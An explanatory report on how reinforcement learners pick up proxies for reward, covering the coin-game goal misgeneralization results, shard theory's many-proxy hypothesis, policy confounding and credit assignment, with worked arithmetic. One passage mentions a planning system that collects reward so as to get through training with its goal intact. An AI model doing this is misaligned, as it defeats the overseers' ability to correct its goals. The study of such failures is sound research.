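# Proxies for reward in reinforcement learning when reward depends on complex task conditions

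## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a proxy for reward is a feature or outcome that accompanies reward during training but is not itself rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

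In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (August 2022), David Udell argued more generally that a simple learner that receives reward only under complicated conditions will internalize many proxies at once. If that is right, predicting what a trained system will pursue in a new situation requires knowing both what its designer rewarded and what else tended to be present when the reward arrived.

### How reward changes a learner

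Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic loop, in which the learner observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and enters a new situation at every step. In the coin game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions are moves and jumps, and the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Reward in this sense is only a number. Udell calls its delivery a "reinforcement event", and this report uses the two terms interchangeably.

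The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After some play, the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more probable in similar situations. The network need not receive the reward as an input, because the algorithm uses the reward to decide how to change the parameters. A policy can therefore become very good at collecting reward without containing anything that represents it.

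Many algorithms also train a critic, a second function that predicts future reward from the current situation. Its prediction V(s) for a situation s estimates the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards still to come and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains, the policy then learns from the critic's error:

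δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the action. Suppose the critic predicts 6 just before the agent reaches the coin. The agent receives 10 and the level ends, so there is no later reward to count and δ = 10 − 6 = +4. The algorithm makes the last action more probable and raises the critic's prediction. Once the critic predicts 10, the error is zero and the coin produces no further change. Credit assignment is the rule that determines which of the preceding computations a reward changes, and by how much.

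The training distribution is the range of situations the learner meets in training and how often each occurs. A situation drawn from that range is "in-distribution". The gate is the set of conditions that must hold before the learner receives any reward. The coin game has a simple gate. A delivery robot might face a harder one, where it receives reward only if it brings the right parcel to the right door while somebody is at home. Lit windows and a car in the drive would accompany reward fairly often, so both are candidate proxies.

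A learner has internalised a proxy if it chooses actions by that proxy, and so continues to follow it when it no longer coincides with reward. Because the two coincide in training, we can only observe this in a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the rewarded outcome require different actions. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for the behaviour of the coin-game agent, which kept its skill at the game in the new levels but used it to reach the wrong place. The term does not cover an agent that fails because it can't get past the first obstacle.

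### What Udell claimed

Udell wrote that, under shard theory, "dumb RL agents" will internalise many "representable-by-them in-distribution proxies" because reward depends on "a complex conditional distribution of task blends".

He illustrates this with a newborn baby, assuming that its cortex starts out random and that its reward circuitry is simple and fixed by the genome. When a lollipop reaches the baby's tongue, the sugar activates the reward circuitry, and a crude rule of credit assignment strengthens whatever computations have just been active, including one that responded to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. After that, seeing a red disk makes the baby more likely to repeat the same movements, which sometimes bring another lollipop and so strengthen the computation again. If screaming happens to bring a red disk within range, the rule also strengthens the computation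 that produced the screaming, and the two computations join into a chain. Sugar on the tongue is the rewarded event, and redness and roundness are proxies. Seeing a red plastic counter would be a distinguishing situation, because the counter is red and round but has no sugar.

Udell suggests that the crude rule might reinforce everything that ran during the last thirty seconds, except whatever was already running just before. A baby does a lot of looking, reaching and crying to get a lollipop, so many computations run in that time and all of them are reinforced. Some only produce random twitches. Udell expects these to have little lasting effect, at most something like a tic, because they do not reliably accompany reward and are about as likely to lead to punishment. On this account, repetition separates proxies from noise. The baby is a thought experiment, and Udell reports no observations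 of infants.

The prediction has four parts, and they can fail separately.

The hypothesis covers only simple learners. Udell argues that early on, a learner gets reward mostly by chance, and the credit rule cannot separate the recent computations that mattered from those that didn't. He explains more capable learners differently, in terms of bargaining among the drives that have built up. He gives no measure of simplicity, so it is hard to say whether the hypothesis applies to a given network. It is also unclear how much of his reasoning concerns the learner, since a hardwired credit rule is part of the training process. Udell lists as a related unsolved problem that people seem to get better at assigning credit as they grow older, which a fixed rule does not explain.

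Reward can teach a network to respond only to features that it can represent. For example, a network needs a red-disk detector to learn to respond to red disks. This rules out much of what a human observer might list as a proxy, and it can also rule out the rewarded outcome. If a gate has five conditions and the network can detect only three of them, it can at best learn to respond to some combination of those three. A very weak learner therefore relies on proxies almost by definition. The claim that learners rely on proxies becomes informative when the network could have represented the rewarded outcome and learns to respond to other features as well.

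Under the hypothesis, the learner takes up many proxies. In Udell's strong version of this claim, every representable proxy that brings in some additional reward will become lastingly established, given enough reward. But an agent that already runs right without fail earns no additional reward by attending to the coin, as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end. Read strictly, then, Udell's claim allows one of two perfectly matched features to get all the credit for the reward, which would leave the learner with fewer proxies than "many" suggests. How far that happens depends on the update rule. Udell also infers that it should be fairly easy to get a learner to internalise a chosen proxy by making sure that the proxy contributes to reward in training.

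The last part of the hypothesis is the proposed cause, which is that real-world tasks come mixed together in combinations that keep changing. For example, a lollipop may turn up in a kitchen or a shop, with or without crying beforehand. No single cue works every time, so the learner relies on different cues on different occasions, and each gets some reinforcement. The coin game is a poor test of this because running right worked in every training level. If Udell is right about the cause, learners should pick up more proxies from richer tasks than from simple ones.

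Udell calls the result a "straightforward consequence" of the gate. Langosco and colleagues are more careful about the related claim that agents will misgeneralize. They hold that a varied training environment and a correlated proxy are both necessary for this but not sufficient, even together, because it also depends on which features the network and the training algorithm favour. They expect a learned proxy to be easier to learn than the rewarded outcome, for instance because it is simpler or because the agent encounters it more often. Udell's sentence includes no similar claim about which proxies agents learn.

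### Its place in shard theory

Shard theory is a research programme associated with Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as influences on decisions ("shards") that reward forms and particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, and credit goes to the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to visit. The person then tends to seek friendship in similar situations. Shard theorists apply the same account to artificial networks. Pope gave a reason in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment. He thinks that humans learn mainly in much the same way as neural networks are trained, by reducing prediction errors and through reward signals. In Udell's version, simple shards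 form first, around proxies, then chain together into larger ones, which eventually negotiate over what the whole agent does. The hypothesis about proxies concerns only the first of these steps. It requires only a set of features and a rule for dividing credit, so one can accept it and reject the claim about negotiation.

### Two rival accounts and what would tell them apart

Udell names two competing hypotheses and calls both relatively unsupported. In the first, the learner adopts a single proxy, picked more or less at random from those available in training. In the second, it pursues reward itself, a view that Turner has argued against at length. The designers hoped the agent would learn to pursue the coin, but an agent that pursues reward would drop the coin as soon as something else gave more reward. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development, also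 lists the goals developers intended, reward, and the correlates of reward as separate hypotheses about what a future system will pursue.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, discuss later counterparts to all three accounts: a system that seeks reward or something close to it, a system with an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and a "kludge" of motivations that together bring in high reward. The arbitrary goal is the one loose match with Udell's list, because it need not accompany reward in training. A system capable of long-range planning could collect reward to get through training with its goal intact, which Udell's simple learners could not do.

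They also give a reason to doubt that many piecemeal motivations would last. Whenever the system has no ready-made habit for a training environment but knows what would earn reward there, the update favours general motivations over narrow ones. Varied tasks would therefore make such a mix less likely to last, whereas Udell expects variety to multiply proxies. The two arguments are compatible if the outcome depends on the learner's ability, because a system that cannot represent what earns reward has only narrow cues to go by. However, Mallen and Shlegeris note that training may contain few enough kinds of incentive for a handful of narrow motivations to suffice, and that narrow habits are faster.

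The candidates are hard to test because they can behave alike in training. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that the best-adapted versions of each all behave the same way in training and diverge only in new situations. Whether a test can distinguish them therefore depends on which new situations the experimenter builds.

In an invented example, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end during training, and the trained agent now comes to a fork. Each path has a total pull, which is the sum of the strengths of the features along it. The agent takes one path over the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is that path's total pull minus the other's. The many-proxy agent has strength 2 for rightward movement, 1 for the wall and 0.5 for the coin. The single-proxy agent has strength 2 for rightward movement and nothing else.

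| Fork | Many proxies | One proxy | Reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, against a coin and a wall on the left | 62% right | 88% right | the path it has evidence will pay |
| Right, against a coin alone on the left | 82% right | 88% right | the path it has evidence will pay |
| Up, with a coin, against down, with nothing | 62% up | 50% up | the path it has evidence will pay |

Behaviour at the top two forks does little to distinguish the two proxy-driven agents, since both mostly go right and could appear to have learned only a direction. Adding or removing features one at a time shows the difference. Removing the wall changes only the many-proxy agent's behaviour. The coin attracts that agent equally strongly at every fork. At the second fork it lowers the share of right turns from 88% to 82%, and at the third, where nothing competes with it, it makes the agent more likely to take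 the coin's path than the other. Evidence for Udell's account would therefore be several features that can each steer the same network when the others are absent or balanced. Evidence for the single-proxy account would be one feature that explains the choice at every fork, and a different feature when the experimenter repeats the training from another random starting point. Each network has to be checked separately, because ten agents with one arbitrary proxy each would, on average, look like a single agent with ten proxies.

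Testing whether an agent seeks reward requires a different experiment. The experimenter moves the reward to a path that has none of the old cues, gives the agent evidence of the change without updating its parameters, and watches whether it switches paths. An agent that pursues reward should switch at once, and one that follows proxies should continue as before. The test is fair only if the agent can find out what is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues used agents that chose actions from the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames, so these agents could not have noticed a change in reward that the screen did not show. Their running past the coin is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a system with more information about its own training might come to pursue reward.

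Udell wrote that, on priors, the programme's attempt at a comprehensive theory of learned values was "probably not going to pan out", and that some facts about people that it doesn't explain might well refute it. He thought its more confident predictions could be tested immediately on existing agents, but he ran no such tests and left experiments and preregistered predictions to later posts.

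## How a condition on reward makes other features predict it

Let θ stand for the task in a given episode (one run from start to finish), including its layout and circumstances, and let h stand for the history, meaning everything the learner has observed and done so far. The gate is a condition C on the two, and the reward is

r = 1 if C(θ, h) holds, and r = 0 otherwise.

For a delivery robot, the task θ specifies the address and whether anybody is at home, and h records which parcel the robot picked up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also treats the task as a variable and calls each value of θ a level, so a training distribution assigns probabilities to levels. Any feature that occurs more often when the reward condition C holds than when it doesn't will predict reward, even if the feature isn't part of C.

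### Rewards for completed steps

If the condition requires steps in a certain order, designers can write it as a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of stages, u₀ is the starting stage, and F is a set of final stages. The rule δᵤ gives the next stage from the current stage and the events that just occurred, and δᵣ gives the reward.

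In their main example, an agent on a grid has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. In u₁, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. Walking into the office therefore gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent has already reached the coffee, which may have happened many steps earlier. The agent's position determines the reward only in combination with the machine's state.

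Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the stage as an input, which helps it learn from less experience. An agent without that input has to infer the stage from its observations, and any feature that tends to accompany the stage can help. The format can express sequences, loops and prohibitions, but not conditions that require counting past events without limit.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose the robot earns reward only if it has the right parcel, is at the right door, finds somebody at home and arrives before noon. If these four conditions are independent and each holds in 30% of episodes early in training, the robot earns reward in 0.3⁴ = 0.81% of episodes. Among episodes where it has the right parcel, it earns reward in 0.3³ = 2.7%, which is 3.3 times the overall rate. The robot also has the right parcel about 37 times as often as it earns reward.

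More generally, if condition i holds with probability pᵢ, then

P(reward) = p₁p₂…pₙ and P(reward | condition i) = P(reward)/pᵢ.

Meeting one condition multiplies the chance of reward by 1/pᵢ, however many other conditions there are. A fifth condition at 30% would cut reward to 0.24% of episodes. The right parcel would still multiply the chance of reward by 3.3, and would be 123 times as common as the reward. With four conditions, the right parcel raises the chance of reward from 0.81% to 2.7%. This is a gain of less than two percentage points, and 1,000 episodes would contain only about eight rewards from which to detect it.

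Features outside the gate also predict reward, though less strongly, when they correlate with one of its conditions. Suppose the windows are lit in 80% of episodes when somebody is home and in 20% when nobody is. Windows are then lit in 38% of all episodes, and somebody is home in 63% of those. If the lights are independent of the other three conditions, the chance of reward given lit windows is 0.63 × 2.7% = 1.7%, about twice the overall rate. A car in the drive can predict reward in the same way. If each of the four conditions had ten such features, reward would have forty-four correlates, counting the conditions themselves. This makes the "many" in Udell's hypothesis plausible as a claim about what is available to learn.

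Steps in a real chain are not independent, and some predict reward very little. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game with a long chain of steps. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, which requires stone, which requires a wood pickaxe. During training, the learning algorithm DreamerV2 collected wood in 92.7% of episodes, made a wood pickaxe in 59.6%, collected stone in 42.7%, placed a furnace in 1.8% and found a diamond in 0.0%.

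Crafter rewards each of these steps the first time it occurs in an episode, so reward doesn't depend on a single condition. Suppose instead that a designer rewarded only the furnace and the success rates stayed the same. In practice they would probably fall, because the agent would no longer be rewarded for the early steps. The chance of reward would be 1.8% across all episodes, 1.9% in those where the agent collected wood, and 4.2% in those where it collected stone. Wood would be almost useless as a predictor because the agent collects it in nearly every episode. If only the diamond were rewarded, DreamerV2 would have received essentially no rewards for any feature to correlate with.

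These probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated by counting episodes. For example, with 1,000 episodes under another gate, 50 of them rewarded, one could compare how well a porch light and a random swing of the robot's arm predict reward.

| Feature | Present in rewarded episodes (of 50) | Present in unrewarded episodes (of 950) | Chance of reward when present |
|---|---|---|---|
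| Porch light | 48 | 95 | 48/143 = 34% |
| Arm swing | 5 | 95 | 5/100 = 5% |

The overall rate of reward is 5%, so episodes with a porch light are almost seven times as likely as average to bring reward, even though two thirds of them bring none. The arm swing occurs in a tenth of both groups, so it does not predict reward.

This difference is harder to see in small samples. If the robot makes 1,000 kinds of irrelevant movement, each in a tenth of episodes, about nine of them will occur by chance in 11 or more of the 50 rewarded episodes and will appear to double the chance of reward. These chance correlations disappear with more episodes, as *Shard Theory* predicts for random twitches.

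### Steps, places and appearances

Some correlates are steps that the gate requires. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens and needs a key to open one. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Taking a required step, such as picking up a key, makes reward more likely, whereas switching on the lights in an empty house doesn't bring anybody home. Another key is worthless only when the agent already has enough to open the remaining chests.

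Places and directions can correlate with reward because of how the designer generates levels. One example is the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe another, a maze in which a mouse usually finds its cheese in the top-left corner. The designer can adjust the strength of this correlation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin game with an adjustable range of coin positions, for example anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level.

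Several visible features of the rewarded object can also each predict reward. In the maze used in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a yellow line and nothing for anything else. The experimenters randomised the layout and the line's position, so location did little to predict reward. But every rewarded object was both yellow and a line, so the rewards did not indicate whether the designer intended the goal to be the colour or the shape.

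A designer can weaken the correlation between reward and features such as location and appearance by varying the levels, but this is not enough when the learner's own behaviour produces the correlation.

### Policy confounding

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this effect policy confounding. In its Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. The agent then walks to the far end and chooses between a green and a purple goal. The reward is +1 for the matching goal, −1 for the other goal and −0.1 for each step.

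A competent agent creates a link between the signal and location that the maze itself lacks, for example by going up after green and down after purple. Suppose both signals are equally common, the agent follows this rule in a fraction q of episodes, and it then stays on its path. The chance that the signal was green, given that the agent is on the upper path, is also q. If the agent ignores the signal and heads from there to the green goal, its average payoff at the goal is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This is 0 if it picks its path at random and 1 if it always follows the rule. In the latter case, location predicts reward as well as the signal does, so the agent can forget the signal once it is on a path.

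For the formal definition, let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the network keeps, such as the location alone. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next situation differ in the same way. The left side is the reward in the situations that π actually visits. The "do" on the right means setting the kept features by intervention and considering every situation compatible with them, including those that π never reaches. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because an optimal agent gets there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

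Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from data the current policy has just collected. They then tested the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which made them slide from one path to the other. The average score on the icy maze over ten training runs first rose, then fell as the agents settled into their preferred paths.

The experimenters tested what the agents were using by swapping the remembered signal for the other colour and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence in the top right-hand cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps it had none there, and its influence at the start had grown. The correlation here becomes reliable because the agents have become good at the task, whereas the baby in Udell's example picks up proxies while it is still incompetent.

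The same thing can happen when the agent sees everything it needs. In a second environment, Diversion, the observation always shows the agent's row and column. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom one. A correlate can also be something the task never requires. If the start is fixed and the agent always makes the same moves, the number of steps so far determines where it is, so it can use the step count to choose its next move. Suau and colleagues based that example on work by Song and colleagues, who found game-playing agents using the timer and background clouds as cues.

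The reliability of the correlation depends on how well the agent plays. Suau (2025) calculated it in *Breaking Habits* for Key2Door, a corridor in which the agent must fetch a key from one end before opening a door at the other. The table shows how often the agent has the key when it stands at location 6, the last cell before the door.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 |
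|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 83.2% |
| 60% | 93.1% |
| 70% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Even when an agent moves randomly, its location predicts fairly well whether it has the key. An agent that takes the best action nine times in ten almost never encounters a case where this prediction is wrong. If an agent that relies on location starts a test at location 6 without the key, it will walk straight to the door and receive no reward for reaching it.

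Broader experience weakens the effect. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, and these agents performed optimally in both the original and the altered environments. When the experimenters cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, recent behaviour dominated it and performance on the icy maze fell. Keeping 10% of the agent's actions random prevented this. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones worked in the T-maze and in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. Judging from the table, this may be because an otherwise perfect agent choosing between two actions would still take the best one 90% of the time, and so would hold the key at location 6 in 99.9% of cases.

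The experimenters designed these small grid worlds to expose the effect, and they make no claim about how common it is in realistic settings. They cite simulated robots that failed when started in postures that the robots' own policies would not produce. Those robots may have been relying on a correlation, or they may have had no practice recovering from such postures.

### What blending tasks adds

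Udell attributes the many proxies to both the gate and a blend of tasks. Blending weakens each correlate of reward but can increase the number of them. Suppose training mixes ten equally common tasks, each with reward in 5% of episodes, and the porch light appears equally often in all of them. If the light raises the chance of reward to 34% in one task and makes no difference in the other nine, the chance of reward given the light is only 7.9% across the mixture. But each of the other tasks can have its own equivalent of the porch light, so the mixture can contain ten weak correlates instead of one strong one. A learner that can tell the tasks apart can recover the full 34% by responding to the light only in the task where it predicts reward, which resembles the context-dependent responses in Udell's account.

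When training mixes easy and hard tasks, features that are more common in the easy tasks also predict reward. If half of all episodes take place indoors and are rewarded 9% of the time, and the rest take place outdoors and are rewarded 1% of the time, the overall rate is 5%. Episodes with carpet are then rewarded nearly twice as often as the average episode, even if carpet makes no difference to any indoor task.

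*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) identified a further effect in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. A network trained on several tasks has to represent the features that each one needs, so it can use one task's features as shortcuts for another. If the correct answers to two tasks tend to agree in training, even the best possible classifier for one will put some weight on the other's features.

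They tested this on synthetic data with known causes, measuring how much of a network's sensitivity was to features irrelevant to the task. On one dataset, the share was 12.8% for networks trained on a single task and 24.6% for networks trained on two. On another, where each image held two digits side by side, the share rose from 26.1% to 32.8%, and the classifier for the right-hand digit made more use of pixels on the left. Accuracy on new data fell by two to three percentage points on both datasets, although training accuracy rose slightly. This supports Udell's claim that mixing tasks increases reliance on proxies, but only indirectly, because the networks received no rewards and took no actions, and the experimenters built the data so that the relation between the two answers would change.

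### From a correlate to a learned proxy

All of these probabilities describe the training data. Whether a learner responds to a correlate also depends on what else it can detect. A robot that can check all four conditions gains nothing from looking at the windows, since it already knows whether the delivery will earn a reward. If it can check the parcel, the door and the time but not whether anybody is home, the windows help it predict reward. When the other three conditions are met, its chance of reward is 63% if the windows are lit and about 10% if they are dark. These probabilities don't show whether a network that could detect all four conditions would respond to the windows anyway.

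Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory leaves the same gap. They prove that a policy pursuing a proxy can score almost as well as possible in training when few levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal, but they explicitly do not model which of the nearly optimal policies training will find.

Suau's experiments in Key2Door show that the learning rule can determine whether agents still succeed from a new starting cell. He trained two sets of PPO agents in the same corridor, from the same starting cell. One set learned from estimates of the total future reward after each action, and the other from those estimates minus the critic's prediction. Both sets learned the original task, but when Suau moved the start to location 6, the first did poorly and the second did well. When he also rescaled the differences within each batch of experience during training, as most PPO implementations do, agents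 trained by the second method failed from the new start too.

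## How updates strengthen correlated features and divide credit among them

The two sets of agents in Suau's corridor differed only in the number by which training multiplied each update. That number is one factor in the policy-gradient rule, the basic method of training a policy from reward. Suppose the learner is in situation s, takes action a and receives reward r. The rule then changes each parameter w by

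Δw = η (r − b) ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The derivative measures how much a small increase in w would have raised the logarithm of that probability, so it is zero for any parameter that had no effect on the choice. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The baseline b is the reward the learner could expect in that situation, usually estimated by the critic. The update makes the action more probable if the reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. When an action's reward comes only later, r is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the action.

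### The corner and the cheese

Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze goes left or right, and receives 1 if it reaches a piece of cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It can detect two features. The feature x₁ is +1 when the corner of the maze is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The feature x₂ is +0.5 when the cheese is on the right and −0.5 when it is on the left. The smaller number represents a fainter signal, such as a small object on a large screen. The policy is

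p(right) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In training, the cheese always lies in the corner, so the two features always agree.

For this policy, the derivative with respect to wᵢ is (1 − p)xᵢ if the agent goes right and −pxᵢ if it goes left. With both weights at zero, the agent goes right half the time, so its expected reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.5. In this example, η is 1 and the cheese is on the right. If the agent goes right, w₁ rises by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and w₂ rises by half as much, 0.125. If it goes left, it receives no reward and w₁ rises by (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) × 1, which is also 0.25. Without the baseline, a success would raise w₁ by 0.5 and a failure would leave it unchanged. The average change would be the same, but individual updates would vary more.

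The baseline matters more once the agent is good at the task. When the agent already goes the right way 98% of the time, another success raises w₁ by 0.018 without a baseline and by only 0.0003 with one. An algorithm without a baseline therefore keeps strengthening an action through a long run of successes, even if the agent tries nothing else. This may be why Suau's agents did poorly from location 6 when they learned from total future reward. Rescaling the differences within each batch enlarges any remaining small errors, which would fit his finding that rescaling brought the failure back.

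Every update multiplies x₁ and x₂ by the same number, so w₁ always changes by twice as much as w₂, whatever the reward and baseline. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays equal to 2w₂. When the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches 4 with the cheese on the right, w₁ is 3.2 and w₂ is 1.6. The corner contributes 3.2 to the total and the cheese 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and leaves the corner on the right, the total is 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. The agent then goes to the corner with probability σ(2.4) ≈ 92%, even though it only ever received rewards for reaching the cheese.

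The corner's signal is twice as large as the cheese's and contributes four times as much. A larger feature gains more weight, and each unit of that weight has more effect, so its contribution grows with the square of its size. The agent has still internalised both features, and at a fork with cheese on one side and no corner on either, it would go to the cheese with probability σ(0.8) = 69%.

These figures depend on the starting weights. Suppose w₁ starts at −1 and w₂ at +2. The two contributions cancel whenever the features agree, so the agent begins by choosing at random, as before. Training adds the same 3.2 and 1.6, leaving weights of 2.2 and 3.6 and contributions of 2.2 and 1.8. When the experimenter separates the features, the agent follows the corner only 60% of the time. More training on agreeing features would not remove this effect of the starting weights, because it never changes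 what the agent does in training. A network that has already learned something else could therefore divide credit quite differently from one whose weights start near zero.

### How value spreads to earlier cues

In many tasks, the reward comes long after the actions that led to it. Temporal-difference learning handles this by letting the critic learn from its own later predictions. After each step, it changes its prediction for the situation the agent has just left by

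V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here δ is the error introduced earlier, and α is the critic's learning rate. Suppose an agent always passes a lamp, a hall and a door before reaching a chest, and opening the chest gives a reward of 1. All predictions start at zero and, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, change as follows.

| After episode | Lamp | Hall | Door | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
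| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Value moves back by one situation per episode, so the lamp, three steps before the chest, eventually has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The critic assigns this value because the lamp reliably comes before the reward, whether or not the lamp helps cause it.

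The policy learns from the same error. If an action takes the agent from a situation worth 0.2 to the lamp, then δ = 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.2 = 0.46, and the algorithm strengthens the action before any reward has arrived. Animals that work for tokens they can exchange for food show a similar effect. If the lamp stops leading to the chest during training, δ becomes negative and the lamp loses its value, but this correction no longer happens once training is over.

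*Reward Function Design*, an essay on how the choice of reward shapes an agent's motives, applies this to agents that plan. Such an agent evaluates a plan with its critic, since it can't query the reward function in advance. Training makes the critic approximate the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, and inventive plans are inherently unfamiliar. The essay gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug even though taking it would trigger reward, because the person acts on learned predictions that weigh against taking it.

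### Udell's thirty-second rule

The learner in *Shard Theory* uses only the crude thirty-second rule and has no critic. We can apply this rule to the 1,000 deliveries in the earlier example, of which 50 earned a reward. Suppose each reward adds one unit of strength to every computation that became active shortly before it. A computation that responds to the porch light gains 48 units, and one that swings the robot's arm gains 5.

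The arm swing has gained 5 units, less than the light, and another thousand deliveries would bring it to 10. Repetition alone does not remove the swing, so Udell's account also depends on the punishments. If 50 of the unrewarded deliveries ended in punishment and the robot swung its arm in a tenth of them, the swing would lose those 5 units.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward has the same effect without any punishment. If the rule adds r − b each time a feature appears, where b is the average reward of 0.05, the light ends with 48 − 143 × 0.05 ≈ 41 units and the swing with 5 − 100 × 0.05 = 0. On average, each episode then adds the covariance between the feature and the reward, which is zero for any feature that doesn't predict reward.

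Even without a baseline, the policy gradient's updates to random movements cancel on average, because rewards also change the policy when the agent doesn't make those movements. Suppose a twitch occurs with probability 0.1 and has no effect on reward. A reward after a twitch raises the total that controls twitching by 0.9, and a reward after no twitch lowers it by 0.1. Since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, the two balance on average. In a short run they won't balance exactly, but these chance errors grow only with the square root of the number of rewards, whereas the gains of a useful computation grow in proportion to that number.

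Under Udell's rule, each feature's strength depends only on its own record, so the lit porch gets its credit regardless of how much the car in the drive has received. If a learner works this way, every feature that regularly comes before reward gains strength, and the learner should develop many proxies. Most algorithms with a critic divide credit differently.

### Competition between cues

Psychologists who study conditioning in animals worked on the same problem decades earlier. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, describe the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. When a signal A, such as a tone, comes before an outcome, such as food, the strength of the association between them changes by

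ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T)

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, α is the salience of signal A, β depends on the outcome, and V_T is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The rule subtracts V_T from λ to get the error, whereas earlier theories subtracted only the strength of A itself. All the signals on a trial therefore share one error, so the strength one signal gains is no longer available to the others.

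Suppose two cues with saliences 0.3 and 0.1 always appear together, and let β and λ both be 1. The first trial raises their strengths from zero to 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining error is 0.6, so the second trial adds 0.18 and 0.06. The strengths stay in a ratio of three to one as their sum approaches 1, so they level off at 0.75 and 0.25. If the animal has fully learned the stronger cue beforehand, the error is zero when the weaker one appears, and the weaker cue gains no strength, an effect psychologists call blocking.

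| How the cues learn | Salience 0.3 | Salience 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each cue has its own error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared error, cues appear together from the start | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shared error, stronger cue already at 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Shared error, stronger cue already at 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As Siegel and Allan (1996) note in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a standard way of training simple neural networks. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, writes it as a prediction of reward v = w·u, where u records which cues are present, and an error δ = r − v. This is the critic's error when there is no later reward to count. A critic that adds up weighted features therefore divides credit as the table shows. It would give the corner 0.8 and the cheese 0.2, the same four-to-one split as in the policy, because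 a feature's squared size acts as its salience.

Under blocking, a feature can accompany every reward and still gain no strength. This fits Udell's condition that a proxy "marginally garners some additional reinforcement", but it implies that forty features that always appear together might add only as much as a single feature.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* calls the same effect "Finders Keepers". Early in life, a child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. The child later learns that particular brain signals predict it too, but by then there is no prediction error left, so this knowledge creates no new desire. A cue learned first can also keep an animal from learning a more salient one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape during a season when the tree has no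 smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape, even though the smell is the stronger cue, and later ignores the smell when it occurs alone.

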